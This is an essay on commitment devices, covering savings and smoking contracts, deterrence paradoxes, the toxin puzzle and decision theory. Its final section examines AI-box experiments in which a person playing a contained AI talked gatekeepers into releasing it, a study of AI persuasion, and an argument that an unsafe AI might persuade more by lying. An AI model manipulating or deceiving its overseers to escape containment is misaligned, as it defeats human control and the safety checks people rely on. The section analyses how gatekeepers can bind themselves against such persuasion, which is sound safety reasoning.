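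The replication differed from the original study because Ariely no longer had the instructions and Hyndman and Bisin moved the task online. Fewer than half of their participants submitted all three texts, whereas the original study reported no dropouts. Participants in the replication also couldn't owe money, which weakened the late penalty. The original figures also have a problem. Under the stated pay rule, people with a single deadline earned about $7 for errors and lost $12 for lateness, so on average they should have owed $5. When Hyndman and Bisin asked about this, Ariely recalled that the issue had never come up.

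Other studies also cast doubt on whether intermediate deadlines generally help. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) found that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination nor raised completion rates on a long task. According to Hyndman and Bisin, the task was to log 75 hours of study in five weeks for $95. More than 60% of people without weekly deadlines finished, compared with about 40% of those who had them. But the original finding that people want to bind themselves has held up.

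### A savings account with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 clients an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so clients who had no trouble saving had little reason to want it. 202 clients, or 28%, opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open one.

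After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients who received the offer than in a control group. This difference was roughly four fifths of what those clients had held at the start. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is firmer that the offer made clients about 10 percentage points more likely to increase their savings at all.

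About half of the account holders never added anything to their opening deposit, so the average combines two very different groups. Still, clients didn't seem eager to leave. They renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year.

Most clients bought a locked money box to which only the bank had the key, but they could easily have broken it open. Someone saving towards a target amount could have borrowed the missing sum for five minutes, shown it to the bank and withdrawn everything, though Ashraf and colleagues saw no sign that anybody did. A restriction that a determined person could get around may still be enough to resist a passing temptation. Some clients may also have wanted protection from spouses and relatives more than from themselves, and the bank's rules gave them a reason to refuse a relative who asked for a loan.

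### Betting on giving up smoking

A smoking contract is easier to interpret because it concerns one temptation. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had the same bank offer smokers an account they could pay into for six months. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Eleven per cent signed up and deposited an average of 550 pesos, about as much as they would have spent on cigarettes.

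The bank scheduled the six-month test weeks ahead, so a smoker could pass it by abstaining for a few days. Giné and colleagues therefore relied on a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, and smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. The figures depend on what one assumes about people who missed the test.

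The lower figure is more plausible. If the offer helped only the 11% who signed, a gain of 3.4 points overall means that 31 in every 100 signers stopped smoking because of the contract. About 34 in 100 had passed the six-month test, so nearly all of them would owe their success to it. A gain of 5.7 points would require 52 in 100, which is possible only if many signers quit after failing, or if the offer also helped people who turned it down. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts, and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as they disclosed.)

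The other 66% of signers failed and lost their deposits. They had put in less money than those who succeeded, so perhaps they stood to lose too little. They may also have stopped paying in once they realised they were going to fail.

### Penalties too small to work

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) argues that many people choose contracts that are too weak for them. In another Philippine experiment, a bank offered people an account that required regular deposits and let them set their own penalty for falling behind. 27% accepted, and 80% of those who accepted chose the smallest penalty allowed. Offering this account raised average savings by far more than offering one that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of the account holders defaulted, and each lost about a day's wage.

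The woman with the unpleasant task can make the same mistake. Suppose she expects to weight the future by 0.7 on the day of the task, but will actually weight it by 0.5. She then expects the task to feel like −0.4 when it will feel like −2.

| Penalty for skipping, paid on the day | What she expects to do | What she does | Value to her the day before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Skip | Skip | 0 |
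| 1 | Do the task | Skip and pay | −0.5 |
| 3 | Do the task | Do the task | 1 |

She sees no difference between the two penalties, and the smaller one looks safer in case something goes wrong. Only people who are partly aware of their bias get hurt this way. If she had been completely unaware of hers, she would have seen no need for a contract and lost nothing, and if she had understood it fully, she would have chosen the larger penalty.

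John's data fit this account fairly well. People whose survey answers showed present bias and an awareness of it were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did. Nearly all clients either stopped after the first deposit or completed their plan. John takes this as evidence against bad luck as the cause of default, since bad luck would have interrupted people at various points. Conflict within households and excessive optimism about income also have some support as explanations.

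### Contracts that people sign by mistake or expect to break

Taking a commitment contract doesn't prove that someone has a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered contracts to 1,248 people in a study of gym attendance. Many took contracts that committed them to going more often, and attendance rose. But about half of them also took a contract that committed them to going less often. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make someone want both. Carrera and colleagues conclude that take-up partly reflects noisy judgments of what a contract is worth. Demand fell when they made people more aware of their own inconsistency, and they estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall.

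A high failure rate isn't proof of a mistake either. If the woman is ill one day in ten, and the task costs her 14 on those days, a penalty of 3 leads her to do the task when healthy and pay the penalty when ill. The day before, that contract is worth 0.75 to her on average. A penalty of 11 would make her do the task even when ill, but that contract would be worth only 0.60, so she is better off with the one she expects to break occasionally.

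Detkova and Egor Stoyan looked for this kind of planning in an experiment reported in *Essays in Experimental Economics* (Detkova 2025). Students could commit to transcribing a certain number of lines of Greek letters a week later, and they set their own penalties. They knew there was a 10% chance that the lines would be much longer. Each student could design one contract that applied only if the lines were long and another that applied regardless of length. A student who thought she needed a $1 penalty to finish 10 long lines, but set the same penalty for 20 lines of either length, presumably expected to fall short if the lines were long. By this test, 38% of the contracts that Detkova could classify allowed for failure.

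That estimate is probably too high. Detkova ran the same comparison against contracts that applied only to short lines, which would identify people planning to fail even at the easy task. Nobody has a good reason to do that, yet the share was 20.5%. If carelessness accounts for about as much in the main comparison, the share who really planned for failure is closer to a fifth.

Detkova also estimates how many failures in earlier studies could have been planned. A sensible person wouldn't sign a contract they expected to break more often than it changed their behavior. The difference in success rates between signers and people without a contract is therefore a rough upper limit on planned failures.

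| Study | Signers who failed | Most that planning could explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrera and colleagues, gym visits | 35% | 43% |
| John, regular saving | 55% | 45% |
| Giné and colleagues, smoking | 66% | 25% |

Planning could therefore explain every failure at the gym, but well under half of the failures among the smokers. Most of the smokers who lost their deposits must have expected to do better or signed without much thought.

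### Telling other people

Many people announce a diet or a resolution hoping that embarrassment will hold them to it, like Schelling's buyer who named his top price in public. Surprisingly little direct evidence shows whether a public pledge binds people better than a private one.

The closest test is an experiment in Christine Exley and Jeffrey Naecker's 2017 paper, *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*. Students could sign a contract to forfeit up to $15 of a gift card if they missed a workshop. Some chose in private, while others knew that people would hear about their choice. More students wanted the contract when others would know. According to Detkova's summary, 58% of the 31 people with public contracts attended, compared with 52% of the 29 with private ones and 55% of students who had no contract. The gap between public and private contracts would have disappeared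 if two more people in the private group had attended. Publicity made students more willing to sign, perhaps because signing makes a good impression, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them more likely to attend.

A more encouraging meta-analysis of goal-setting experiments, also from 2017, by Tracy Epton, Sinead Currie and Christopher Armitage, found that goals changed behaviour more when people set them publicly. But it compared different experiments, and those with public goals may have differed in other ways. Ariely and Wertenbroch's students chose public deadlines when they could have set private ones, but only the public deadlines carried a grade penalty, so we can't infer from their choice how much the audience mattered.

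### Forecasting your own resolve

To choose the right penalty, people have to predict how strongly they will be tempted. They seem to predict correctly when the temptation will be stronger. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) describe an experiment by Yaacov Trope and Ayelet Fishbach in which people set their own penalties for missing minor medical procedures, and set higher ones when the procedure was more unpleasant.

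They are worse at judging the amount. In a 2019 study, Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin asked people to predict how much tedious work they would choose to do later, and found them largely unaware of their own present bias. Researchers have tended to find more self-knowledge when they infer it from the contracts people take. Detkova suggests that this may be because such contracts rarely allow very small penalties. When her participants could choose any amount up to $15, many chose less than $1, as if a token sum would be enough. She also cites Anastassia Fedyk's finding that people judge other people's present bias more accurately than their own.

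People can also mispredict how they will act under pressure from someone else. In 2001 the psychologists Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them three sexually harassing questions. Sixty-eight per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one. Woodzicka and LaFrance then had 25 other women asked three questions of the same kind in what the women believed was a real interview, and all 25 answered all three.

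## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

It is hard to resolve to do something if you can already see that you will have no reason to do it. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation is in this position. The threat may prevent an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, the government has nothing left to deter, and retaliating would kill millions of people without saving any of its own. According to Frederick Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, an influential view dating to the 1950s holds that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that a serious threat to retaliate massively against a nuclear attack could be entirely rational.

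Selten's test rejects the incumbent's threat of a price war because it assumes that a rational player drops a plan once carrying it out is no longer in the player's interest. Some philosophers deny this. Others accept it and ask how a rational person could then make the threat sincerely.

### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked whether such a threat could be morally right. He described a "special deterrent situation", in which the defender reasonably and correctly believes four things:

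- Preventing a terrible and unjust offence probably requires a real intention to harm innocent people in return.
- That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The harm threatened is enormous, but roughly equal to the harm of the offence, or smaller.
- If the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Requiring a real intention excludes cases where a bluff would be enough, and Kavka thought few actual situations would qualify. But he noted that writers on nuclear strategy often claimed that deterrence works only if the defender really means to retaliate.

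Kavka added one moral premise. If a disaster is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as doing anything else would probably leave others suffering serious injustice. The act must also carry at most a small risk that they will do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He included that limit so that even people who think such killing is always wrong could accept the premise.

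Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm, and retaliation would do another 100. The chance of an attack is 10% if the defender does not intend to retaliate and 1% if it does. The expected harm is then 10 without the intention and 2 with it, so the defender should form the intention. But after an attack, retaliating raises the harm from 100 to 200 and achieves nothing.

It follows that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on, which is the first paradox. This contradicts the common belief that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, and Kavka admits that the case for that belief is strong. A man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a heart attack seems as bad as a murderer. So does a man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult, even if the neighbour stays polite. Kavka answers that most intentions matter because of the acts they lead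 to, but a deterrent intention also affects what somebody else does. If it works, the act never happens, and a person can want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

According to the second paradox, a rational and morally good person can't form the intention to retaliate. She isn't good if she doesn't treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and she isn't rational if she does but is still disposed to retaliate. A vengeful person doesn't have this difficulty and so can do the right thing here, which is to form the intention.

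The third paradox is that the good person should therefore try to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that leaves her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka answers the objection that bluffing would be easier by saying that she can try both, and that if the disaster is bad enough, even a small extra chance of preventing it is worth having. Thomas Nagel had argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, because a justified act would preserve it. Kavka responds that starting the process may be right even if it makes her a worse person. By the same reasoning, a government that is already corrupt enough to intend retaliation may be wrong to reform.

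One can avoid these conclusions by rejecting the moral premise. Kavka cites Anthony Kenny, among others, as arguing that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. A defender who agrees with that argument has to accept the higher chance of an attack.

### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) poses the problem without an enemy or a moral question. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind.

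If you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, the outcomes are as follows.

| | You drink | You don't drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You intend to drink at midnight** | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **You don't intend to drink at midnight** | −$10,000 | $0 |

Whatever the scanner finds, not drinking leaves you $10,000 better off. The best outcome is to intend to drink and then not drink, but you can't plan that, because someone who plans to change her mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink. It is also hard to plan to drink, because you know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not.

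An ordinary commitment would solve the problem. You could sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin, or hire a killer to shoot you in that case. But the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. At midnight, you can only tell yourself that you will drink it.

Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act, much as a belief is based on evidence, and not an order that people can give themselves. You can't believe that it is raining just because somebody offers you money to believe it. Similarly, a million dollars gives you an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that philosophers still disagree about exactly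 what prevents you from forming the intention.

The incumbent in the entry game faces the same obstacle if it relies on resolve alone. Kavka allowed one exception in the toxin case. A person who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself might be able to form the intention, because she would lose something by breaking the promise.

### If the plan was worth adopting

In a 1984 paper, David Gauthier argued that a rational government could both threaten to retaliate and carry out the threat. As MacIntosh (1991) summarises the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, intending to retaliate is rational if it has the best expected results, and acting on a rational intention is also rational. A government that accepted this would launch its missiles after an attack because, with the figures above, the policy had seemed likely to reduce the harm from 10 to 2. Brams and Kilgour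 objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a precommitment ensures that the retaliation will happen.

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) denied that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. He argued that forming the intention to retaliate and retaliating are different acts at different times, so one can be right and the other wrong. He admitted that this leaves an odd verdict on the officers in the missile fields, who protect their country and are also ready to commit massacres. He answered that both can be true of the same person, and that only a Last Judge needs a single verdict. He also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States actually practised.

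Gauthier later withdrew his defence of deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he keeps the idea that a plan can give someone a reason to act, but applies a stricter test. His main example is a pair of farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. One needs help next week and can return it the week after. He plans to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. In one version, he gets 5 if he harvests alone, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if he takes his neighbour's help and gives none. If he always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, he won't return the help. His neighbour knows this and stays at home, so the farmer harvests alone and gets 5.

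Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons, because carrying out a commitment is rational if it leaves you better off than never having made it. The farmer gets 8 instead of 5, so he should return the help, and since he knows this, he can sincerely promise to. By the same test, you should drink the toxin, because $990,000 is better than nothing.

To persuade doubters, Gauthier imagines a couch with straps and a tube that will pour the toxin into your mouth at eight in the morning. Most people would accept a bad night on the couch and a day of illness for a million dollars, so he thinks it must be even more sensible to sleep in your own bed and decide to drink the toxin yourself. But the straps get you the money by removing your choice in the morning, so their usefulness doesn't show what you should do if you still have that choice.

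Threats usually fail Gauthier's test. A failed threat leaves the threatener with the outcome he was trying to prevent, and carrying it out makes things worse. If the rival enters and the incumbent fights, the incumbent gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have had without the threat. A policy of making threats can pass, though. Suppose the incumbent follows such a policy in ten towns, where eight rivals stay out and two enter. It earns 82 if it fights both entrants, compared with the 40 it would have earned by sharing every market, so fighting passes Gauthier's test even if the second entrant comes in the last town.

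No policy can justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because the loss from carrying it out would exceed anything the policy could gain. A rational government would therefore not carry out such a threat, and because it knows this, it couldn't sincerely make one. Gauthier admits that rational people therefore can't make some threats that would have helped them. He concludes that no account of rationality can recommend what looks best from every point in time.

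He treats assurances and failed threats differently because a threat's failure shows that making it was a mistake, while the farmer who receives help got what he wanted. The difference is real, but it better explains why the farmer needn't regret his promise than why he should now return the help.

Edward McClennen defended a related view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His "resolute" chooser adopts a plan and follows it because she adopted it, unless she learns something she hadn't allowed for. His best argument is that resolute choosers do better by their own standards. The day before, the woman with the unpleasant task expects a payoff of 1 if she is going to do it and 0 if she isn't. If she is resolute, she gets the 1 without paying for a contract or risking a penalty. The main objection, given in teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that this view leaves the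 agent too little to decide when she acts and makes her resemble a machine locked into a plan.

### Intentions that can survive temptation

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman takes a position between always keeping to a plan and always choosing afresh. He argues that because people have limited time and need to coordinate with others, they do better with habits that make them slow to reconsider their decisions. But he wants to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, obeying a generally useful rule even when you can see that breaking it would be better this time.

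In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman adds a test for cases where a person does reconsider. Sticking to an intention can be rational if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad you had stuck to it and would regret it if you hadn't. The woman's task passes this test. She would rather skip it on the day, but by the next day the effort is over and the benefit has arrived, so she is glad if she did it and regrets it if she didn't.

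Drinking the toxin fails Bratman's test. If you drink it, tomorrow evening you will be ill, and you will wish you hadn't, because you would have had the million dollars anyway. A government that had retaliated for no purpose would have even less reason to be glad. Bratman's view therefore allows people to resist a passing temptation without requiring them to carry out a plan that has become pointless.

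Under this test, a rational person still can't win the million, which Gauthier regards as a defect in any theory of rationality. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), Edward Hinchman offers a counterexample to the test and argues that commitment depends on whether you can trust your earlier self, which a forecast of regret may not settle.

### Making yourself irrational

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agrees with Gauthier that it can be useful to be someone who carries out a costly plan, but denies that this makes carrying it out rational. In a case he adapts from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational, so threats no longer have any effect on him. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes the passage in which he reels about the room and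 tells the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to continue.

It was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would have been irrational not to. But nobody would conclude that his behaviour under the drug is rational too. Parfit calls such cases "rational irrationality".

The drugged man doesn't really deliberate, so Parfit also describes someone who does. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. She frees herself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who believes it is always rational to ignore threats. The risk is small, because he now has nothing to gain by threatening her. One day he forgets that she has changed and threatens to blow them both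 up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and he blows up the island.

Parfit argues that she was right to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse, since she knew that refusing would be disastrous for her and better for no one. If he is right, an act can be irrational even when it benefits someone to believe it rational. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) uses the same example directly against Gauthier. However, her refusal may also be irrational by Gauthier's 1994 test, because death is worse than a slavery that still left her life worth living, unless the freedom she had already enjoyed made up the difference.

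Gauthier complains that a view like Parfit's requires a rational person to outwit her own rationality. Parfit accepts this, and even suggests that she might need a hypnotist to give her the useful false belief and make her forget where it came from. He doesn't count this against a theory of what people should do, since true beliefs about rationality, like other things, may or may not benefit them. The coconut case is hard to answer, because the only reason to refuse is that it was useful to be disposed to refuse.

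### Choosing a policy before knowing the facts

Updateless choice returns to a view close to Gauthier's earlier one, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, developed it into a decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent compares the policies it could follow, each of which specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. It follows the policy that would do best on average, judged by the beliefs it had before learning which situation it was in. The agent still notices what happens, but it doesn't use that information to choose a different policy.

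An updateless agent drinks in the toxin puzzle because a policy of drinking is worth $990,000 and a policy of not drinking is worth nothing. It would also pay a driver who rescued it from the desert only because he could tell it would pay him later. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a blog post, argues that natural selection could favour minds that pay in such cases even when they see no future benefit. Parfit's objection applies here too, since a disposition may help someone survive without making each resulting act rational.

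An updateless agent facing a threat considers what policy would have been best before it received the threat. Suppose the agent loses 10 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. If every threatener can predict the agent's policy and threatens only those who will give in, an agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing. But some threateners may threaten everybody, whatever they predict.

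| Share who threaten whatever they predict | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of giving in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 |

Suppose an agent loses 10 by giving in to a threat and 100 if it refuses and the threat is carried out. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than 10% of threateners carry out a threat that has failed. An agent that starts with an estimate of 5% will refuse even when it knows it has met a threatener who will carry out the threat, and will lose 100 instead of 10. An agent that starts with an estimate of 20% will give in to every threatener.

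The same dependence appears when the agent makes the threat. With the earlier figures, retaliation doubles the harm of an attack, so it is a good policy only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than half. After the same attack, an updateless government that had expected the policy to cut the chance from 10% to 1% will retaliate. One that had expected a cut to only 6% won't, because its expected harm would have been 12 with the policy and 10 without it. The attack is evidence that the deterrent was weaker than the first government thought, but an updateless government ignores that evidence when it decides whether to retaliate.

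The theory also doesn't settle whose policy comes first. If each side takes the other's policy into account, a threatener has no reason to threaten a target who has already settled on refusing, but a target will give in to a threatener who has already settled on threatening everybody. Each side wants the other to be the one who adjusts, which is how the commitment races in Kokotajlo's argument begin. On Parfit's island, the threat-fulfiller and the threat-ignorer each had a policy that looked good beforehand, but the combination of the two policies led to both their deaths.

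### Forming a commitment and keeping it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a government has good reason to form the intention to retaliate, whether a rational government can form that intention, and whether it should act on it after an attack. A yes to the first doesn't imply a yes to either of the others. The table applies each view to a case in which only a sincere threat of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack.

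| | Would it help to have the intention? | Can a rational government form it? | Should it then retaliate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Kavka** | Yes | Not while it is also morally good | No |
| **Gauthier in 1984** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Gauthier in 1994** | Yes | No | No |
| **Parfit** | Yes | Only by changing its dispositions or beliefs | No |
| **Updateless choice** | If the starting beliefs favour it | Yes | Yes, if it adopted the policy |

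An automatic device avoids the difficulty of forming the intention to retaliate, because nobody has to decide whether to retaliate after an attack. The government only has to switch the device on before any attack, when it has a good reason to do so. Kavka mentions such machines as one way to make a threat believable, alongside handing the decision to people who are eager for revenge. The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* would have worked this way if the Soviet leaders had announced it in time.

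Retaliation by the machine is as pointless as retaliation ordered by a president. The wrong, if there is one, now lies in having built the machine, and its builders have to take false alarms into account as well as attacks. Suppose a false alarm would lead to the same 200 units of harm as an attack followed by retaliation. The machine then reduces the expected harm below 10 units only if the chance of a false alarm is less than about 4%. A government that relied on intention alone could check whether the attack was real before retaliating.

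The builders of an automatic retaliation machine might add a switch to stop it after a false alarm. But a president who sees real missiles land could also use the switch, and would have to decide whether to let the retaliation go ahead. An enemy who knows about the switch will try to guess what the president would choose.

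## Pledging not to release or trust an AI

One proposal is to keep a very capable AI on sealed hardware, connected to the outside world only by a text link to one person, until people are convinced that it is safe. Only that person, the gatekeeper, could release it, so the plan works only as long as he refuses. People who like the plan tend to think that refusing is easy because, whatever the AI writes, the gatekeeper "can always just say no."

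The gatekeeper certainly has that ability, since only he can type the word "yes". But the claim is also a prediction about what he will want to do after hours of conversation with something that may argue much better than he does. The job-interview experiment showed that people's forecasts of their own resolve are unreliable, so the prediction needs some evidence.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky turned the disagreement into a game, the AI-box experiment. He played the AI, and someone who doubted that words alone could free it played the gatekeeper. They typed in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve to believe anything, as firmly and as far in advance as he liked. If he hadn't released the AI by the end, he received $10, or $20 in the second game. Both players agreed to reveal only the outcome.

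The person playing the AI could not offer the gatekeeper anything real in return for letting the AI out. He won only if the gatekeeper released it voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words didn't count.

Both gatekeepers released the AI. By his own account, Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, so the AI was released in three of the five games.

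Yudkowsky fairly describes the results of such tests as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three releases by five gatekeepers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they weren't. Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can judge whether the same one would have worked on another person. The secrecy is meant to keep outsiders from learning what happened and telling themselves that they would never have fallen for it.

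The games also differ from the real situation in two ways. A gatekeeper who releases a make-believe AI harms nobody, so he has less reason to hold out than a real one would, but he faces only a human opponent, who should be easier to resist than a real AI. The games show that someone who has firmly resolved to refuse can still give in to text on a screen, but we can't infer from them how often a real gatekeeper would.

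### What the gatekeeper may not do

The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. These rules rule out most of the ways players in earlier sections bound themselves.

| Way of binding oneself | What a gatekeeper might do | What the rules say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to look | Stop reading the AI's messages | He must keep talking for the agreed time |
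| Sharing the decision | Require a committee's consent | He decides alone and may not consult friends |
| An automatic penalty | Arrange to destroy the AI's hardware if it argues for release | Forbidden until the minimum time is up |
| A delay | Insist on a week to think | The AI's player can declare that the week has passed |
| An outside check | Have someone test the AI's claims | The AI's player supplies the test results |
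| Resolve | Decide firmly to refuse | Allowed, with or without reasons |

Only the last row is fully open to the gatekeeper, so the games test resolve rather than commitment. This suited their purpose because the people Yudkowsky was answering had claimed that resolve was enough. But the games are not evidence that a gatekeeper who had really bound himself would give way.

The money is a partial exception. The first two gatekeepers released the AI and gave up $10 and $20. The three later gatekeepers apparently had far more at stake, and two of them held out. The larger penalty may have helped, but the later players were also different people, more curious than convinced. Even if the three releases had fallen at random among the five games, there would have been a 30% chance that both of the first two games ended in release.

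Secrecy removes another possible penalty, because outsiders learn that a gatekeeper gave in but never see the exchange that might embarrass him. Hal Finney, a reader of the rules, suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that a later change of mind would be more impressive. Public questioning would also make giving in more embarrassing, as it is for Schelling's buyer once he has publicly named his top price.

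Yudkowsky suggests several versions with a committee for other people to try. The chance of release would depend heavily on the committee's rules. Suppose each of five members would give in with probability 60%, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the chance of release falls to about 8%. If a majority is enough, it rises to 68%, which is worse than with a single gatekeeper. If any member can physically open the box alone, it is 99%, even if the members are supposed to act only together. The 8% figure is also too low, because people who hear the same arguments won't decide independently.

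### How persuasive real systems are

A person played the AI in those games, but researchers can now test actual systems. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June that has since been revised, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

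The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and 43 of them came back for a second attempt after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The ordinary workers could earn a £10 bonus, while every other group competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

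| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and this number predicted persuasion well across all the groups.

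In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Persuasion studies of this kind don't test a gatekeeper's pledge, because the participants hadn't promised anyone that they would keep their opinions, lost nothing by changing a rating, and had done nothing to make changing it harder. An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is also a long way from reversing a firm decision. Initial opposition gave little protection, however. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people relatively hostile to the position beforehand and 3.7 among those relatively favourable, though some of that difference may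 be because hostile people had more room to move.

Two of the findings could help someone design a commitment. The first is that limiting the AI's messages would reduce its influence to that of a very good debater, which is still considerable. A gatekeeper could impose this limit mechanically before the conversation starts.

The second is that the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments responded. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A gatekeeper who couldn't release the AI until several months after its last message might therefore lose most of his enthusiasm by then. That is an extrapolation from short chats about policy, and it assumes he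 has no contact with the AI while he waits.

### What being persuaded is worth as evidence

The gatekeeper could also decide in advance to ignore the AI's arguments altogether. This sounds closed-minded, but there is a reasonable case for it.

Suppose he starts out thinking the AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe AI would persuade him to release it 95% of the time, and an unsafe one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, once he has been persuaded, the probability that the AI is safe is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. He has learned almost nothing about its safety, because either kind of AI would probably have persuaded him.

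| Safe AI persuades him | Unsafe AI persuades him | Chance that it is safe, once he is persuaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 95% | 46% |

The last row allows that an unsafe AI may be more persuasive because it is willing to lie. If so, being persuaded should make him slightly more suspicious.

Whether 51% is enough depends on the stakes. If releasing a safe AI brings a benefit *B* and releasing an unsafe one does harm *H*, release is worthwhile on average only if the probability of safety exceeds *H* / (*B* + *H*). This threshold is 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit, and 99.9% if it is 999 times the benefit. With the first row's figures, being persuaded changes the right decision only if the harm exceeds the benefit by less than about 6%.

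The weak point is the assumption that an unsafe AI would persuade him almost as often as a safe one. Someone who can check each claim might be much better at telling them apart. Participants in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't do this. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. An expert gatekeeper with time to investigate should do better, though he would face a more capable system on a subject where false claims may be harder to detect.

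He has to adopt the policy before the conversation, because if the AI persuades him, he will no longer believe the probability is 51%. He will think he has heard an unusually good argument and that the calculation was meant for weaker arguments. He therefore has reason to back the policy with more than resolve, such as a second lock whose key is held by someone who never talks to the AI.

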